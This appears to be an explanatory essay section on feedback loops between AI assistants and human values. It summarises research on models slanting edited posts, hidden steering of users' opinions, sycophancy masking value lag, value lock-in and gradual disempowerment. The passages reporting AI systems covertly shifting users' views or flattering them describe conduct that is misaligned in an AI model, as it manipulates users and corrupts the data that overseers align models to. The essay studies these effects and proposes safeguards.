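If reflection helped Alice, she should still endorse her conclusion months later, after she has lived with it and the conversation is no longer fresh in her mind. If she soon regrets it, it was probably not well considered. But lasting approval isn't enough, since the shifts that Teng and colleagues produced by hidden steering also seemed to last. Her approval is more convincing if it persists after she learns how the assistant chose its questions.

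Different users should also reach different conclusions. If nearly everyone who discussed quitting with an assistant decided to stay, that would be suspicious, because people's savings, health and ambitions vary. Some convergence is harmless, as when people learn the same facts. In Li and colleagues' experiment, opinions within groups moved closer together during the discussion, especially among people who had talked to the chatbot. The source of the variation matters, so Alice's conclusion should depend on her circumstances and values, and hardly at all on which version of the assistant she used or whether it asked about her savings before asking about her colleagues.

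Her reasoning should also hold up without the assistant. Li and colleagues partly tested this by removing the chatbot before the discussion, but the discussion followed within minutes and covered the same policy. For a harder test, researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that asks questions, one that gives verdicts, or no assistant, then weeks later ask them to work through an unfamiliar decision alone and answer new objections. If the people who had practised with questions did no better than those who had received verdicts, the assistant that asked questions would have helped them with one decision without improving their ability to make later ones.

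## What happens when AI changes the shared values it is aligned to?

Suppose Alice's assistant gradually persuades millions of its users that comfort matters more than ambition. Those users then write posts, rate replies and answer surveys, and the company trains its next model on that data. The next model also favours comfort, and it is well aligned by the usual test of matching what people want.

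### How the loop works

Models learn what people value from the text people write and the ratings they give to models' replies. Some developers also ask the public to help write the principles a model should follow. All this evidence now comes from people who may already have picked up ideas from an earlier model.

Changes in word use are easier to trace than changes in values. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) searched unscripted podcasts, where speakers can't paste in ChatGPT's text, for words that the model uses unusually often. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than expected, based on words whose use had followed a similar pattern before the release.

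In one experiment, 496 people played a picture game with an AI that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the AI, they used its word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23%.

Use of "delve" later fell below its expected level, around the time people began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, though "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed popular. People can evidently turn against an influence once they notice it, but a change in which values seem obvious is much harder to notice than an unusual word.

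AI can also change the data it is aligned to without changing anyone's mind, because people may use it to write their survey answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and estimated how many had done this. Across recruitment platforms, the estimated share ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. A developer who trained a model on such answers would partly be training it on another model's output. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers about this problem, one respondent feared "aligning to a wrong target".

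Each round can look fine. Suppose 60% of people think adult children should care for their ageing parents at home, and a model gives this majority view when users ask. Before the next model is released, 5% of those who disagree adopt the majority view. Support is now 62% in a new survey, and the next model is aligned to that result. If the same share of the remaining minority switches each round, the minority shrinks from 40% to about 24% after ten rounds. At every release, the developer would find that the model agreed with most users, and that the agreement had improved.

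### Small slants that spread

In that example the model only repeats what most people think. A model with a slant of its own can also change what most people think. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models tended to shift the opinions expressed, mostly in the same directions, such as in favour of gun control and against atheism. A model's stated opinion only moderately predicted its slant. For example, the models expressed favourable views of atheism but edited posts against it.

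Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled a social network in which AI edits everyone's posts. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, with weight *s*, and the edited opinions they read. The AI moves each opinion a fraction *p* of the way toward a point it treats as neutral. If everyone is equally stubborn and the network is balanced, the average opinion eventually shifts by

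(1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*)

times the average effect of a single edit. With *s* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.1, this is about 1.9, so edits that tilt posts by 2 points out of 100 would move average opinion by nearly 4. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the shift reached 8.9 times the one-off effect. That ratio can be large partly because the one-off effect is small. The model also keeps people's original opinions fixed. If developers trained a new model on the shifted opinions, the process could start again from there.

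A single instruction can slant a chatbot's answers. Researchers reproduced a feature of the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok backed up pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they removed a guideline that called for "challenging mainstream narratives". A company can therefore correct a slant, but it can also create one without its users noticing.

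### The lock-in hypothesis

Values are locked in when they become so entrenched that people are unlikely to revise them later. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the feedback loop between people and AI can lock in a whole population's values, whereas Charlie's therapy chatbot locked in one person's preferences.

In one example of the mathematical model, 100 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking imprecise measurements, so each could eventually find the answer alone. They also tell the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements.

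People mistakenly treat the AI's report as independent evidence. The report is partly based on what they told the AI earlier, so they count their own beliefs twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their overconfidence, and its next report is even more confident.

Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, and *n* the number of people. Each time confidence passes from people to the AI and back, it is multiplied by *n*λ₁λ₂. If this product is above 1, the influence of early measurements grows exponentially. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, too slowly to offset this growth, so the group becomes certain of a wrong number determined largely by early errors. If the product is 1 or less, everyone's own measurements lead them to the truth.

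Lock-in therefore requires both feedback and excessive trust. If people discounted the AI's report enough to allow for their own contribution to it, the feedback would fade. But with 100 people, weights just above 0.1 on each side are enough for lock-in.

This seems to make lock-in almost inevitable for a product with millions of users, but only if the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If it instead gave each of the 100 people a weight of one hundredth, *n*λ₁λ₂ would equal λ₂, and beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model also assumes that there is a right answer. Questions of values may not have one, but a group could still become certain of a view mainly because of who spoke first.

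They then simulated the process with opinions in ordinary language. One hundred copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, took on opinions from a Reddit debating forum about four questions, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority" played by the same model. It was presented as an expert but knew only what the copies believed. On all four questions, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. The simulation shows that a group can become more extreme by consulting a summary of its own beliefs. But the copies received no new evidence about the questions, and language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

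Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with general concepts at the top. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. By their main measure, a set of concepts is diverse if two picked at random usually belong to distant branches.

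The diversity of these concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among heavy users, all six measures of diversity indicated a loss after such switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on more recent human data. The topics people discuss with a chatbot are also a poor measure of their values, since users may ask for more sermons just because the chatbot writes them well.

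### Does AI narrow people's views or widen them?

Experiments on writing give clearer evidence of narrowing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a language model made stories individually better but more alike. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a chatbot-style model produced less varied essays as a group. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that writing converges even when people use models from different companies, so switching assistants may not help much.

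*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. More than 800 people suggested unusual uses for objects such as a tyre after seeing examples from ChatGPT or from earlier participants. Their suggestions became examples for later participants, which created a feedback loop. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced more varied suggestions, and variety grew faster, but individual suggestions were no more creative. These participants saw AI ideas alongside human ones and then had to think of their own, whereas people who write with an assistant can accept its wording. AI may therefore add variety when people use it as one source of ideas among many.

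The claims that models make are also becoming more varied. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted the distinct claims that 27 models made about 155 topics and found that variety had increased substantially over three years. But every model made less varied claims than the top pages of a web search, and larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. So whether an assistant broadens Alice's outlook depends partly on what she would have read without it.

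Some of the narrowness in language models' ideas is a default that developers can change. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), 99 people produced more varied ideas than 99 separate sessions with a language model, but giving each session a different persona eliminated the difference.

### A lag that looks like alignment

An AI assistant can make it harder for a population to adapt its values, even if the assistant is unbiased and serves each user faithfully. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models people whose values need to change with their circumstances, for instance as a population ages. People learn from experience which values suit the new conditions. Meanwhile, each person's assistant estimates their values from the past and pulls them toward that estimate. Because the estimate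 is always slightly out of date, the assistant pulls people back toward their earlier values.

This example has a single value and no random variation or influence from other people. Conditions change at speed *v* = 0.01, the person learns at rate *w* = 0.1, the AI influences the person with strength *a* = 0.3, and the AI updates its estimate at rate *l* = 0.1. Eventually conditions, the person's value and the AI's estimate all move at the same speed, with constant gaps between them.

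The AI closes a tenth of its gap to the person at each step, so to keep moving at 0.01 it must trail them by *v*/*l* = 0.1. It therefore pulls them back by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 per step. To advance by 0.01 regardless, the person needs a forward pull of 0.04 from experience. At a learning rate of 0.1, that requires them to be 0.4 behind conditions. In general, as Tomašev and colleagues derive, the lag is

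(*v*/*w*)(1 + *a*/*l*).

If the AI has no influence, the lag is only 0.1.

| Strength of AI influence (*a*) | How far people trail conditions | How far the AI trails people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A developer who checked only how well the AI matched its users would get the same result in every row, even though people in the last row are ten times as far behind as those in the first. Users in the last row would also have no more reason to leave. In the model, people use an assistant less as it drifts from their values, but with the paper's standard settings, use stays at about 95% when the gap is 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and sycophancy makes it worse by hiding the gap from users.

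The main simulations had 1,000 people with assistants and 60 dimensions of value. Under steady change, stronger AI influence left people further behind and worse off. In a smaller experiment with a sudden, extreme change, a population with an influence strength of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with a strength of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily. Faster updating reduced the problem, as the formula predicts. In the worked example, raising *l* from 0.1 to 0.3 halves the lag to 0.2.

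Institutions can slow down too, because laws and workplaces partly follow what people value. Suppose they move toward people's present values at a rate of 0.1. With the numbers above, conditions would change at 0.005 per step without AI influence and at 0.002 with it. People would trail conditions by 0.08 rather than 0.4, but only because conditions would have nearly stopped changing. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

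AI influence is harmful in the model almost by assumption, because the assistant pulls people toward their past values and never teaches them anything. A real assistant that explained a new pension law could help its users adapt faster. But if people learned about the world mainly through an assistant that filtered it to fit their old values, they would adapt even more slowly.

### Stagnation or uncontrolled drift?

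Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence and update faster when its user has fallen behind. This requires deciding what counts as falling behind. Their model treats whatever suits present conditions as the right direction, which they concede is a serious limitation. For example, if a society began to reward contempt for a minority, assistants that held people to their earlier values might protect human rights.

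In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry that culture could change in ways that no longer serve people. They argue that societies have stayed partly aligned with human interests because they needed people to take part. Ideas needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined everyone who adopted it would tend to die out. AI removes some of this protection because machines can now produce ideas, pass them on and learn from one another's output. Ideas could then spread without benefiting anyone, and faster than people could judge them, even if no AI system seized power.

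An extension of Tomašev and colleagues' model illustrates part of this argument. In it, two people have no contact, but their assistants learn from each other. If the assistants learn much faster from each other than from their users, they become alike but remain different from both people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. A more immediate weakness is that nobody has measured how much of today's culture spreads without human approval. The decline of "delve" suggests that people still reject some of what machines pass on. The argument gives a good reason to watch for drift but does not show how fast it is happening.

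Stagnation and drift can come from the same mechanism, since an AI that influences people has to pull them toward something. Pulling them toward their own past causes stagnation, while pulling them toward a model's slant or what other models produce causes drift. A company's fixed principles would pull everyone toward one point. Suppose two groups live in conditions that suit values of +1 and −1, and the company's principles are at 0. If the principles pull as strongly as experience does, the groups end up closer together, at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never meet.

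A population can also have both problems at once, with views clustering more and more tightly around an average that is itself moving. Correcting one may worsen the other. Updating the AI's target faster reduces the lag, but it also brings opinions the AI has just changed into the target sooner.

### Protecting the target

Developers could base the alignment target on opinions that people formed without AI. It is sometimes easy to keep participants from using AI to write their answers. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use it, they detected no use. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but also lowered the quality of the answers. Neither measure helps if participants type their own answers but got their opinions from a chatbot.

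To deal with that, researchers could randomly assign some people to go without AI for several months before a public consultation, then compare their answers with those of people who carried on as usual. As in the sycophancy trial, the abstainers would still live among people who use AI, and the comparison would also miss any influence from before the study.

Surveys from before chatbots became popular are free of their influence, but a model permanently aligned to them would never update. In the formula above, *l* would be zero and the lag would grow without limit. Old surveys are more useful for comparison. If opinion has moved far since those surveys, and furthest among the heaviest users of AI, developers should find out why before training on the newer opinions.

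Randomly giving users different versions of a model, which can reveal steering, could also help a company correct its training data. If the groups' values diverged, the company could give less weight in training to the part of the difference that the models caused. This would weaken the double counting in Qiu and colleagues' model. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run such randomised studies. But the correction would also discount good changes. If an assistant accurately described factory farming and its users came to care more about animals, their new concern would deserve to count. The company would therefore have to look at how the model had changed people's minds, as well as how much.

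A model does not need to know where each opinion came from to preserve variety. On the care of ageing parents, it could present both views and roughly how many people hold each, instead of giving only the majority's answer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single set of principles with several for different contexts. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how people's writing adapts to AI and finds that personalised models can also preserve variety under some conditions. Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation may only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

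Companies may have little reason to run these checks unless someone requires them to. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU's AI Act obliges developers to test whether their models shift users' opinions. They also doubt that the EU's rules for large online platforms would prevent this harm.
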